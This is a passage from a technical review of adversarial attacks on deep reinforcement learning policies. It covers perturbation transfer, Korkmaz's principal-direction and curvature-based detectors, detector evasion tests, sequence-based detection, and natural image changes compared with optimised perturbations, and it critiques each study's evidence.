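That still does not make those patterns non-robust features in Ilyas and colleagues' sense. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) repeated the relabelling experiment on ten classes of photographs, using perturbations that each work on many images. Networks trained on the relabelled images reached 23.2% accuracy, compared with 74.5% when each image had its own perturbation. The shared perturbations also transferred less well to other networks. A direction that works in many states may therefore contain less useful information than one tailored to a single state. The comparison is imperfect because Park and colleagues optimised each shared perturbation over many images, while Korkmaz used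 only one state.

Perturbations can also transfer because networks are similar internally, even when the perturbations contain no useful pattern. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that represent more features than they have internal dimensions. The features' internal directions therefore overlap, and an attacker can combine many small overlaps to change the output. In artificial tasks, the share of perturbations that transferred between networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' internal arrangements became more alike. Correlations in the training data shape these arrangements, so this account also predicts transfer between policies trained on the same game.

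A relabelling experiment for policies would be a more direct test. One could perturb recorded frames until a policy preferred a randomly chosen action, label each frame with that action, and train a new network to imitate the labels. If the new network then earned more than a random player on unaltered screens, that would show that the perturbations contain information useful for play. Korkmaz did not run this test, and transfer alone cannot replace it. One could also check the role of convolution by repeating the between-game transfer test with networks that have no sliding filters.

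### Transfer between robot policies

Later transfer studies mostly concern robots, and many of the policies they test learn from demonstrations rather than reward. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025) tested whether fixed perturbations transfer between policies trained on the same task with different imitation-learning algorithms. The perturbations generally remained effective, but they lowered success rates only slightly on the easy task of lifting an object. All the algorithms used the same type of image encoder, so these results do not separate the effect of the task from that of the network design either.

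Transfer is harder between policies with different designs. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that most earlier adversarial patches, which are printed patterns placed in the scene, worked only on the model that produced them. To improve transfer, Lu and colleagues optimised a patch in a feature space shared between models. *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of patch, including one made with Lu and colleagues' method. Liu and colleagues computed their own patch on a policy called FastWAM and also tested it on other policies, including one called LaWAM. The table gives average success rates over four sets of tasks.

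| Policy | No patch | Random patch | Lu and colleagues' method | Liu and colleagues' patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5% | 62.3% | 48.8% | 35.3% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 81.0% | 41.8% |

These patches are 25 centimetres wide and plainly visible, so they are not small perturbations. On FastWAM, the random patch alone caused more than half as much loss as Liu and colleagues' patch. On LaWAM, the random patch caused a loss of only about 7 percentage points, compared with 57 for theirs, so most of the damage there came from the pattern they had optimised on the other policy.

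## Gradient directions over an episode and the detection of perturbed observations

A perturbation computed in one state can mislead a policy in many others, but a randomly chosen state may not give the direction that the states of an episode have most in common. Korkmaz's *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* introduces RA-NLD (robustness analysis via non-Lipschitz directions), which computes that direction from the policy's gradients in every state it visits. "Non-Lipschitz" here roughly means very steep.

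### The direction that many gradients share

In each state $s_i$, RA-NLD takes the greedy action $a^*$ and computes the gradient of the loss $-\log p_{a^*}(s)$, as FGSM does. This gradient, $g_i$, points in the direction that lowers the probability of the greedy action fastest. It describes the effect of changing all pixels at once, but only by tiny amounts, whereas KMAP changes one pixel completely.

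Simply averaging the gradients would not work, because gradients that point in opposite directions cancel. RA-NLD instead looks for the vector $z$ of length 1 that has the largest average squared overlap with them:

$$\mathcal G=\arg\max_{\|z\|_2=1}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (z^\top g_i)^2 .$$

Each squared overlap equals $z^\top g_i g_i^\top z$, where $g_i g_i^\top$ is the outer product, a table of the products of every pair of entries in $g_i$. The average is therefore $z^\top M z$, with

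$$M=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g_i g_i^\top .$$

The matrix $M$ is symmetric, so it has perpendicular eigenvectors $e_1, e_2, \dots$ of length 1, with eigenvalues $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots\ge0$. Any candidate can be written as $z=\sum_k c_k e_k$ with $\sum_k c_k^2=1$, which gives

$$z^\top M z=\sum_k \lambda_k c_k^2\le\lambda_1 .$$

The sum is a weighted average of the eigenvalues. It is largest when all the weight is on $\lambda_1$, so the direction that maximizes it is the top eigenvector, $e_1$. Korkmaz calls this the principal direction. It has one entry for each input value and can be displayed as an image.

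Suppose a policy has two inputs, and its gradients in two states are (2, 1) and (-2, 1). Their average is (0, 1). The average of their outer products is

$$M=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix}+\frac12\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\-2&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

and its top eigenvector is (1, 0). The policy is most sensitive to the first input in both states, which the plain average misses completely.

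Squaring also means that a gradient ten times as long as another counts a hundred times as much. A few states where the decision was close may therefore determine most of an image computed from thousands of states.

### The feature correlation quotient

To compare two sets of states, $S$ and $S'$, Korkmaz takes the principal direction of $S'$ and measures how well it fits the gradients from $S$:

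$$\Lambda(S',S)=\frac{\mathcal G_{S'}^\top M(S)\,\mathcal G_{S'}}{\mathcal G_S^\top M(S)\,\mathcal G_S}.$$

The denominator is the best fit over all directions, so this feature correlation quotient lies between 0 and 1. Suppose $M(S)$ is the matrix above, with 4 and 1 on its diagonal.

| Principal direction of $S'$ | Fit to the gradients from $S$ | Quotient |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the same as for $S$ | 4 | 1 |
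| at 45 degrees to it | ½ × 4 + ½ × 1 = 2.5 | 0.625 |
| (0, 1), perpendicular to it | 1 | 0.25 |

The quotient depends on the other eigenvalues as well as on the angle. If the diagonal entries were 4 and 3.9, the perpendicular direction would score 0.975, although its image would look completely different. A random direction would score close to zero on an Atari observation, averaging 0.0035 if there were 100 equally strong directions among the 28,224 inputs.

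Korkmaz trained standard policies with double DQN and collected states over ten episodes in each of four games. She compared these states with those from a second run, in which the observations were unaltered, attacked, or changed in a more natural way. The Nesterov attack takes repeated gradient steps with momentum, computing each gradient slightly ahead of the current point. DeepFool treats the network as linear, steps to the nearest point where the action would change under that approximation, and repeats this until the action does change.

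| Observations in the second run | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Nesterov | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| DeepFool | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Elastic-net | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Brightness and contrast | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Compression | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
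| Rotation | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Changed perspective | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Blur | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

Every attack lowered the quotient in every game, and so did every natural change except compression in Pong. Korkmaz attributes the additional drop to changes in the non-robust features and suggests that the quotients could help identify the type of attack. However, the ranking of the attacks by quotient varies from game to game. Carlini–Wagner perturbations gave the lowest quotient of the four attacks in Pong and RoadRunner but the highest in Freeway.

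### Other reasons for a low quotient

In Pong, two unaltered runs of the same policy have a quotient of only 0.49, so 0.34 under the Nesterov attack is a moderate drop and 0.04 under the Carlini–Wagner attack is a large one.

The two runs also visit different states. An attack that makes a Pong agent miss the ball leads to screens that the agent seldom sees otherwise, and the gradients there may differ even without any perturbation. Freeway may have such high quotients partly because the traffic does not react to the player, so most of the screen looks the same however badly the agent plays. To separate the effect of the perturbations from that of the different states, one could perturb the recorded observations from an unaltered run and recompute their gradients, since the perturbations would then not affect which states the policy visits.

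Rotation and changes in perspective also move objects to other pixels. A policy may still respond to the same paddle, but the pixels it is sensitive to move with the paddle and no longer match the old gradient direction.

In Pong, the image for unaltered observations has positive values in the middle of the area where the paddle moves and negative values around the edge. With compression, Korkmaz found a similar image with the signs reversed. The reversal has no meaning, because if $e_1$ is an eigenvector, then so is $-e_1$, and which one a program returns is arbitrary. The quotient squares the overlaps, so the sign does not affect it, and it is 0.49 both with and without compression.

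A gradient also describes only the area very close to an observation. A direction that has little effect there may do harm slightly further out, and the effect of a steep direction may soon level off. Korkmaz's earlier definition of a high-sensitivity direction avoided this problem because it required a large loss of reward. One could apply the same test here by adding the principal direction to every observation in an episode and comparing the score with the score under random directions of equal length.

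### Principal directions after adversarial training

In the principal directions of the SA-DDQN policies, the small groups of sensitive pixels were away from the areas where the standard policies were most sensitive. Korkmaz concludes that correlated non-robust features persist after adversarial training, but in different places. This finding agrees with her KMAP results for RoadRunner and does not depend on replacing pixels with black.

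The images do not show how sensitive the policies are, because every principal direction has length 1. A policy one hundredth as sensitive could produce an equally bright image. The largest eigenvalue would be a better measure for comparing sensitivity. Like the KMAP comparison, this one lacks a control with two separately trained standard policies.

Korkmaz also recorded the squared length of the gradient in each state. In RoadRunner and Freeway, this length varied much more from state to state for the SA-DDQN policies than for the standard ones. She interprets the peaks as moments of extreme instability.

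Part of this variation may come from the softmax. With two actions, the gradient of the loss is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\text{lead}}}\,\big[\nabla_s Q(s,b)-\nabla_s Q(s,a^*)\big],$$

where $b$ is the other action and the lead is $Q(s,a^*)-Q(s,b)$. Suppose the term in square brackets has the same length in every state. If the lead varies between 0.1 and 1, the squared length of the gradient varies by a factor of 3. If it varies between 0.1 and 5, the factor is about 5,000. Adversarial training that widened most leads would therefore produce much larger swings, even if the Q-values were no more sensitive to the input than before. The peaks would still mark the states where a small perturbation is most likely to change the action.

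### Curvature as a sign of a perturbation

The curvature of the loss measures how quickly its gradient changes from one point to the next. *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen, 2023) uses this curvature to recognise perturbed observations one at a time. The detector works without examples of attacks and leaves the policy unchanged.

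The detector takes the greedy action for the observation $s_0$ that the policy has received, and computes the loss $J$ for that action and its gradient. It then takes a small step

$$\eta=\epsilon\,\frac{\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_s J(s_0))}{\|\nabla_s J(s_0)\|_2}$$

and compares the actual loss after the step with the loss that the gradient predicts:

$$\mathcal L(s_0)=J(s_0+\eta)-\big[J(s_0)+\nabla_s J(s_0)^\top\eta\big].$$

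$\mathcal L$ is zero if the loss is linear, negative if it curves downwards, and positive if it curves upwards. In the experiments, $\mathcal L$ was generally negative for normal observations and clearly higher for perturbed ones. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Observation | Loss before the step | Predicted after | Actual after | $\mathcal L$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.22 | -0.08 |
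| Perturbed | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.75 | +0.05 |

To calibrate the detector, Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen record the average and standard deviation of $\mathcal L$ while the policy plays without attack. The detector flags any observation whose $\mathcal L$ is more than $t$ standard deviations from that average. If the average is -0.08, the standard deviation is 0.02 and $t$ is 3, the detector accepts values from -0.14 to -0.02 and flags the perturbed observation in the table. Each check requires computing one gradient and evaluating the policy twice.

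### Why a search would leave such a trace

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen explain the difference by how an attacker finds a perturbation. They assume that the attacker minimises

$$f(s)=J(s,\tau)+D(s),$$

where $J(s,\tau)$ is the loss for the attacker's chosen action $\tau$, and $D(s)$ is a penalty for moving away from the original observation. At a local minimum, $f$ cannot curve downwards in any direction, since the attacker could otherwise reduce it further. For every direction $v$ of length 1,

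$$v^\top\nabla^2 J\,v+v^\top\nabla^2 D\,v\ \ge\ 0 ,$$

where $\nabla^2$ is the matrix of second derivatives. If the curvature of $D$ is at most $c$, the curvature of $J$ must be at least $-c$. Strong downward curvature is therefore impossible at the attacker's solution. Normal observations are not the result of such a search. Training adjusts the network's weights, not the pixels, so the same limit need not apply to them.

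Experiments, rather than the proof, show that normal observations have strong downward curvature. The proof's assumption best fits the Carlini–Wagner and elastic-net methods, which minimise an objective of this form, yet their perturbations were the hardest to detect. The detector caught nearly all FGSM perturbations, even though FGSM takes a single step and does not search for a local minimum.

The usual Atari networks complicate the explanation further because their rectified linear units make every Q-value a linear function within each small region of the input space. Inside such a region, the softmax loss cannot curve downwards, whether or not the observation is perturbed. If the tested networks were of this kind, the negative values of $\mathcal L$ must have come from the step $\eta$ crossing into regions with different slopes. The proof concerns curvature at a single point, so it would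 then be at best a rough guide to what the detector measures.

The length of the gradient matters as well. For small steps,

$$\mathcal L(s_0)\approx\frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\cdot\frac{h^\top\nabla^2 J\,h}{\|\nabla_s J(s_0)\|_2^2},\qquad h=\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_s J(s_0)),$$

so halving the gradient's length quadruples the statistic at the same curvature. Repeating the experiments with steps of a fixed length would show how much of the detector's success comes from curvature alone. None of this makes the measured detection rates less useful.

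### Detection rates by attack

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tested double DQN agents on Riverraid, RoadRunner, Alien, Seaquest, Boxing, Pong and Robotank. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of normal observations by mistake. For comparison, they included a simpler detector, which measures how much random noise changes the loss, and Roth and colleagues' 2019 detector for image classifiers, which measures how noise changes the odds between classes. The table gives the percentage of perturbed observations that each detector caught, from the worst game to the best.

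| Attack | Curvature | Loss under noise | Roth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99–100 | 41–99 | 26–91 |
| FGSM with momentum | 91–100 | 47–99 | 50–93 |
| Nesterov | 87–100 | 57–100 | 52–93 |
| DeepFool | 86–100 | 27–94 | 23–61 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 71–99 | 12–79 | 0–12 |
| Elastic-net | 69–94 | 21–74 | 1–21 |

The curvature detector did best in 40 of the 42 combinations of attack and game. Its advantage was greatest against Carlini–Wagner perturbations, which Roth and colleagues' detector almost always missed.

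A false alarm rate of 1% is still high, because it would produce about 20 false alarms in an episode of 2,000 decisions. If an attacker altered one observation in 1,000 and the detector caught 85% of perturbed observations, only about 8% of all alarms would be correct. A single alarm is therefore weak evidence of an attack, though a long run of alarms would be strong evidence.

### Attackers who know the detector

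Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen also tried to evade their own curvature detector, following a procedure that Tramèr and colleagues published in 2020 for testing defences. They began with feature matching, which makes the network's outputs for a perturbed observation resemble those for a normal observation that calls for another action. This reduced the detection rate of Roth and colleagues' method to between 0.6% and 1.6%, while the curvature detector still caught 86% to 99% of the perturbed observations.

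A modified Carlini–Wagner search worked better. It added $\mathcal L$ to the quantity the attacker minimises, to favour perturbations with normal-looking curvature. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tried many settings, with up to 30,000 search steps, and chose those with the lowest detection rate while reducing the attack's impact by at most 10%. The table shows the percentage of perturbed observations the curvature detector caught, again with 1% false alarms.

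| Game | Ordinary Carlini–Wagner | Modified to evade the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Riverraid | 91 | 65 |
| RoadRunner | 99 | 85 |
| Alien | 95 | 45 |
| Seaquest | 72 | 38 |
| Boxing | 86 | 71 |
| Pong | 85 | 71 |
| Robotank | 71 | 66 |

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen conclude that the detector remains effective. That conclusion is reasonable if the attacker perturbs every frame, since even in Seaquest the detector would flag 38% of the observations instead of the usual 1%. It is less reassuring if one wrong decision can do lasting harm, because the detector missed 62% of the perturbed observations there.

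The 10% limit also favours the detector. There was a trade-off in the search between misleading the policy and avoiding detection, and some attackers might accept a greater loss of impact to evade the detector. Others might find better settings or a different method. The reported rates are therefore upper bounds on the detector's performance against an attacker who knows about it.

### Evidence from a sequence of observations

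Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen describe their method as the first to detect adversarial manipulation in deep reinforcement learning. At least two groups had published detectors earlier, but neither used curvature.

Tekgul and colleagues introduced one such detector in the same 2021 paper as their fixed perturbations. It learns how likely a policy is to take each action after each previous action, and raises an alarm when these probabilities change too much. In Freeway, it made no errors in 12 of 15 combinations of agent and attack. The detector assumes that the attacker perturbs observations throughout the episode, so an attacker can avoid it by perturbing only a few frames.

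In *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022) trained a network to reproduce normal sequences of observations from simulated robots. If its reproduction of the latest observation differs too much from the original in any one component, a second network replaces that observation with an estimate of the true one. Unlike run-time filters that alter every observation, this defence changes only those it flags as abnormal. The researchers trained the second network on perturbed copies of recorded observations, so training it did not require any robot to fall. They report that the defence achieves rewards comparable to those of adversarial training under attack and does not reduce performance when there is no attack.

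Errors that persist over time can be harder to detect than independent ones. Dust on a camera lens, for instance, distorts a whole series of images in much the same way. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, imitated this with noise that carries over from step to step:

$$Y_t=0.95\,Y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t .$$

Leading detectors, which judged each step separately by a model's error in predicting the next state, could not identify such noise. DEXTER, which Nasvytis and colleagues proposed, detected it reliably. It calculates statistics over a series of observations, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values, and looks for unusual combinations. These tests used random disturbances, so they do not show how DEXTER would perform against an attacker who optimises the sequence.

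Nasvytis and colleagues also combined the scores over time with a cumulative sum, which shortened the time to detection. A simple version is

$$C_t=\max(0,\ C_{t-1}+x_t-k),$$

where $x_t$ is the score at step $t$ and $k$ is an allowance for false alarms. One could apply it to the curvature detector by setting $x_t$ to 1 for an alarm and 0 otherwise. With $k=0.2$, the sum stays near zero at a false alarm rate of 1%. Under the modified attack in Seaquest, it would grow by about 0.18 per frame and reach 3 after about 17 frames, provided that the attacker perturbed every one of them.

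### Comparing the rewards with the Q-values

An agent that still receives rewards after training can also check them against its own predictions. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) studies an attacker who takes control of a system and sends the agent a completely invented sequence of states. The attacker first learns a model of the system by observing it, then uses the model to generate the sequence.

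For every step, the detector calculates

$$d=\hat Q(s,a)-r-\gamma\hat V(s'),$$

the difference between the predicted value of an action and the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. It averages $d$ separately for each combination of state and action, which removes the effect of chance. If the errors in the agent's Q-values are at most $\bar\epsilon$, the averages without an attack eventually lie within $(1+\gamma)\bar\epsilon$ of zero. A larger average triggers the alarm.

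Rani and Franceschetti prove that this test eventually detects the attack without false alarms, with high probability, if

$$\Phi_{\min}>2(1+\gamma)\bar\epsilon .$$

Here $\Phi_{\min}$ is the smallest change, over all states and actions, that errors in the attacker's model cause in the expected reward plus future value. With $\gamma=0.99$ and Q-values accurate to 0.1, $\Phi_{\min}$ must exceed about 0.4. The agent's value estimates must therefore be more accurate than the attacker's model of the system. The condition is also necessary for the guarantee to hold under every policy, because some policies might visit only the states where the attacker's model is most accurate.

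This guarantee applies to a finite set of states that the agent visits many times. An Atari agent rarely sees exactly the same screen often enough to average its errors this way.

### When normal and attacked sequences look the same

No detector can recognise an attack whose observations have exactly the same distribution as normal ones. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) expresses this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the normal and attacked distributions of what the agent sees and does. If the divergence is zero, even the best statistical test is no better than guessing.

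Their smallest example has two starting states, A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3. The agent sees the state once, chooses an action and receives a reward. An attacker who always reports the wrong state reduces the expected reward from 1 to 0, but the agent then sees A two-thirds of the time, which makes the attack detectable after enough episodes. If the attacker always reports A as B but reports B as A only half the time, the agent sees A and B with their usual frequencies. The expected reward is then 1/6, so the attacker can avoid detection and still do most of the damage.

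Small pixel perturbations usually fall outside this limit because they produce images that the game would never show. They are detectable in principle, even if a practical detector misses them. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the EPS-AD detector flagged 87% of FGSM observations in Seaquest, 66% of those from PA-AD and 49% from another recent attack. The detectors differ from those in the 2023 tests, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but FGSM was again easy to detect. A detector tested only on FGSM may therefore seem much more effective than it is.

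*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attacks policies with realistic generated images that change the content of a scene, for instance by adding or removing a car. The paper measures realism with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce normal images and makes larger errors on unusual ones. In Freeway, its average error was about 1.0 for the generated images and 3.5 for images perturbed by PGD with a budget of 1/255. This comparison favours the paper's attack, because the image generator used an autoencoder of the same kind to make its images look normal.

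Sun, Liu and colleagues also found that no attack they tested did best on all three goals of changing the meaning of a scene, staying consistent with earlier observations and staying close to the true state. If a pedestrian suddenly vanishes, the new image conflicts with the previous ones. An invented sequence can avoid that conflict, but it drifts from the true state, so a single true observation from another sensor would be enough to expose it.

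## Natural image changes compared with worst-case perturbations

A policy's observations can change without an attack, for example when a camera slips by a degree or a screen becomes slightly brighter. If such ordinary changes do as much harm as optimised perturbations, training a policy to resist only the optimised ones leaves out much of what can go wrong. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz compared six kinds of ordinary change to Atari observations with Carlini–Wagner perturbations. She reports that the ordinary changes do similar or greater damage while looking more like the original screen, and that adversarial training makes policies less robust to them.

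### Six changes that ignore the policy

None of the six changes uses the policy's weights, gradients or Q-values. Two of them have very short formulas. Changing the brightness and contrast of the pixel at position $(i,j)$ gives

$$\hat s(i,j)=\alpha\, s(i,j)+\beta,$$

where $\alpha$ stretches the contrast and $\beta$ raises or lowers the brightness. Shifting the image by $t_i$ pixels in one direction and $t_j$ in the other gives

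$$\hat s(i,j)=s(i-t_i,\ j-t_j).$$

| Change | Effect on the image | Settings in five games |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | rescales every pixel in the same way | $\alpha$ from 0.9 to 2.4, $\beta$ from -275 to 40 |
| Blur | replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood | 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 pixels |
| Rotation | turns the image about its centre | 1.4 to 5 degrees |
| Shift | slides the whole image | at most 2 pixels in each direction |
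| Perspective | tilts the image, so that parallel lines converge | corners move by at most 1 to 3 pixels |
| Compression | discards fine detail and leaves blocky artefacts, as JPEG files do | adjustable strength |

The geometric changes are small. On a frame 84 pixels wide, a rotation of 1.4 degrees moves the middle of each edge by about one pixel, and a rotation of 5 degrees moves it by almost four.

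Some of the brightness changes are much larger. The settings imply a scale from 0 to 255. In JamesBond, with $\alpha=0.9$ and $\beta=20$, black becomes a very dark grey. In Riverraid, with $\alpha=2.4$ and $\beta=-275$, a player would probably notice the change, because if the program cuts off values outside the range, every pixel darker than level 115 becomes black and every pixel brighter than level 220 becomes white.

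The settings also differ from game to game. If Korkmaz tried several and kept the most harmful, the settings depend a little on how each policy responds, though far less than the perturbations in an attack that computes a new one for every frame.

### A distance based on human perception

An $\ell_\infty$ budget would rule out most of these changes. Sliding a white paddle one pixel sideways turns some black pixels white, the largest change a pixel can undergo, yet the picture looks almost the same. Conversely, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* that blurring changes an image's appearance a great deal but moves it only a small Euclidean distance from the original.

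Their alternative, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), compares the activity that two images produce inside an image-recognition network. At each position in layer $l$, the network produces a list of numbers, one for each feature it has learned to detect. LPIPS scales each list to length 1, which gives $\hat y^l_{hw}(x)$ for image $x$, and multiplies its entries by fixed weights $w_l$. It then takes the squared difference between the two images, averages it over all positions and adds up the layers:

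$$d(x,x')=\sum_l\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\|w_l\odot\big(\hat y^l_{hw}(x)-\hat y^l_{hw}(x')\big)\big\|_2^2 .$$

To choose the weights and test the measure, the researchers collected 484,000 human judgements of small image patches. In the main task, people saw a patch with two distorted versions and picked the one closer to the original. Without fitted weights, the best network agreed with these choices 68.9% of the time, compared with 63.2% for Euclidean distance. A person would score 73.9%, because people often disagree with each other. LPIPS is therefore a moderately better guide to appearance than a per-pixel distance.

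Korkmaz prefers LPIPS because she wants to know which changes a person would overlook. Under her definition in this paper, a high-sensitivity direction must keep the LPIPS distance below a limit $\epsilon$ in every state and lower the expected reward to less than a fraction $\delta$ of its normal value. Unlike her earlier definition, this one does not require random noise of the same size to be harmless.

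### The comparison in five games

The table gives the normalised impact on standard policies, averaged over ten runs, followed by the average LPIPS distance from the original observations.

| Change | BankHeist | JamesBond | Pong | Riverraid | TimePilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.982 / 0.066 | 0.451 / 0.262 | 0.995 / 0.613 | 0.928 / 0.271 | 0.567 / 0.134 |
| Brightness and contrast | 0.966 / 0.031 | 0.913 / 0.011 | 1.000 / 0.219 | 0.951 / 0.215 | 0.663 / 0.105 |
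| Blur | 0.979 / 0.167 | 0.635 / 0.071 | 1.000 / 0.035 | 0.946 / 0.144 | 0.589 / 0.201 |
| Rotation | 0.997 / 0.052 | 0.635 / 0.028 | 0.990 / 0.102 | 0.942 / 0.042 | 0.581 / 0.102 |
| Shift | 0.985 / 0.049 | 0.865 / 0.065 | 1.000 / 0.246 | 0.935 / 0.095 | 0.623 / 0.117 |
| Compression | 0.980 / 0.024 | 0.884 / 0.133 | 0.962 / 0.251 | 0.803 / 0.225 | 0.578 / 0.159 |
| Perspective | 0.998 / 0.040 | 0.865 / 0.012 | 0.996 / 0.014 | 0.968 / 0.042 | 0.624 / 0.044 |

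The difference is greatest in JamesBond, where the Carlini–Wagner attack left the agent with 285 points, while the change in brightness and contrast left it with 45 at less than a twentieth of the perceptual distance. The ordinary changes had a smaller perceptual distance than the Carlini–Wagner attack in 27 of the 30 combinations of change and game.

The differences in impact are less informative. In BankHeist and Pong, every change destroyed almost the whole score, and in TimePilot the standard errors of 0.15 to 0.27 are larger than the differences between changes. The TimePilot entry for rotation also looks wrong, because the distance and its error are identical to those for Pong, and the agent's raw score of 3,150 corresponds to an impact of about 0.67 rather than the reported 0.581. These problems don't affect the basic finding that a shift of a pixel or two can ruin a standard policy.

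### Did the ordinary changes really look smaller?

The weights in LPIPS come from people's judgements of distorted photographs. The distortions included the kinds of change considered here, such as changes in brightness and contrast, blur, shifts, perspective and compression, but Atari screens differ from photographs. An Atari screen consists of flat areas and a few small objects, and the smallest object may matter most.

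In Pong, the total loss of score under blur may reflect missing information rather than a fragile policy. A 3 × 3 median filter removes any object that never covers more than four of the nine pixels in its window. On an 84 × 84 frame, the ball is only about one pixel wide and two pixels high, so a blur applied at that resolution would erase it, and a person could not play well without seeing the ball either. LPIPS averages over the whole image, so erasing the ball would barely change it, which may be why blur has a distance of only 0.035 in Pong.

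The comparison also depends on the size of the optimised perturbations. Sun, Liu and colleagues measured LPIPS for several attacks and for two of Korkmaz's changes in Freeway. The rewards are for a policy protected by DP-DQN, which combines pessimistic Q-learning with a generative network that removes noise from observations.

| Change | Reward | Share of actions changed | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
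| PGD, 1/255 | 30.0 | 3.5% | 0.002 |
| PGD, 15/255 | 29.0 | 3.2% | 0.167 |
| PA-AD, 15/255 | 29.0 | 10.3% | 0.237 |
| Rotation by 1 degree | 27.2 | 26.9% | 0.035 |
| Shift by 1 pixel | 26.8 | 22.1% | 0.074 |

Rotation and shift did slightly more harm than the large attacks at a smaller perceptual distance, which agrees with Korkmaz. But PGD with the usual budget of 1/255 was about 20 times closer to the original than the rotation, and that budget is enough to remove all the reward of an undefended Freeway policy. Korkmaz's Carlini–Wagner perturbations had distances between 0.066 and 0.613, so they were probably much larger than 1/255 per pixel. Her results show that ordinary changes can do more damage than a large optimised perturbation while looking closer to the original, but not that they are harder to see than the smallest perturbations that work.

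Sun, Liu and colleagues add that either people can see these geometric changes or denoising defences can remove them. Their autoencoder also made larger errors on rotated and shifted Freeway screens (6.4 and 9.3) than on screens perturbed by PGD at 1/255 (3.5). This is a fair objection to using the changes as a stealthy attack, but it has little bearing on a camera that has slipped, since nobody is trying to hide the change.

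### What the spectra can explain

In Korkmaz's Riverraid spectra, compression lowered the energy $E(f)$ at high frequencies, where the Carlini–Wagner attack raised it. Changing the brightness and contrast lowered $E(f)$ at low frequencies, as did changing the perspective. She suggests that training against high-frequency perturbations makes a policy more vulnerable in other parts of the spectrum.

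Simple arithmetic shows that the curves provide little information about two of the changes. The offset $\beta$ is uniform, so it alters only frequency zero. The factor $\alpha$ multiplies the energy at every other frequency by $\alpha^2$, which is 5.76 for Riverraid. The drop at low frequencies must therefore come from the negative offset or from the pixels it turns black.

$E(f)$ does not depend on where objects are, so a shift changes it only through the strip of new pixels at the border. Yet shifts eliminated nearly all of the score in three games.

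### Are adversarially trained policies more fragile?

Korkmaz applied the same changes, at the same settings, to policies trained with SA-DDQN and RADIAL. The table shows their impacts.

| Change | BankHeist: SA-DDQN | RADIAL | Standard | Pong: SA-DDQN | RADIAL | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.971 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Compression | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.962 |
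| Perspective | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Blur | 0.003 | 0.985 | 0.983 | 0.805 | 0.901 | 1.000 |
| Rotation | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Shift | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

This table does not support the claim that adversarial training makes policies more fragile. The standard policies already fail at these settings, so a defended policy could hardly do worse. The only large difference favours adversarial training, with the SA-DDQN policy losing almost no performance under blur in BankHeist while the standard policy lost nearly all of it. RADIAL gave no such protection there, so this robustness to blur is not a general benefit of adversarial training.

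The main evidence for this claim is a second experiment, in which Korkmaz varied the strength of compression, brightness, rotation and contrast changes. Over a wide range of strengths, the adversarially trained policy lost more performance than the standard one. The difference was clearest for brightness, where an offset $\beta$ between 3.1 and 20 grey levels had an impact close to 1 on the adversarially trained policy and a negligible impact on the standard policy.

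A policy can resist the worst possible change of one grey level and still fail under a uniform brightening of three, because the two effects depend on different sums of the weights. In the earlier example of a linear policy with three inputs, the worst change within a budget $\epsilon$ reduces the greedy action's lead by $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, whereas a uniform offset $\beta$ changes it by $\beta\sum_i w_i$. The table compares the weights from that example with a second, invented set.

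| Weights of the lead | $\sum_i\lvert w_i\rvert$ | $\lvert\sum_i w_i\rvert$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, -0.4, 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

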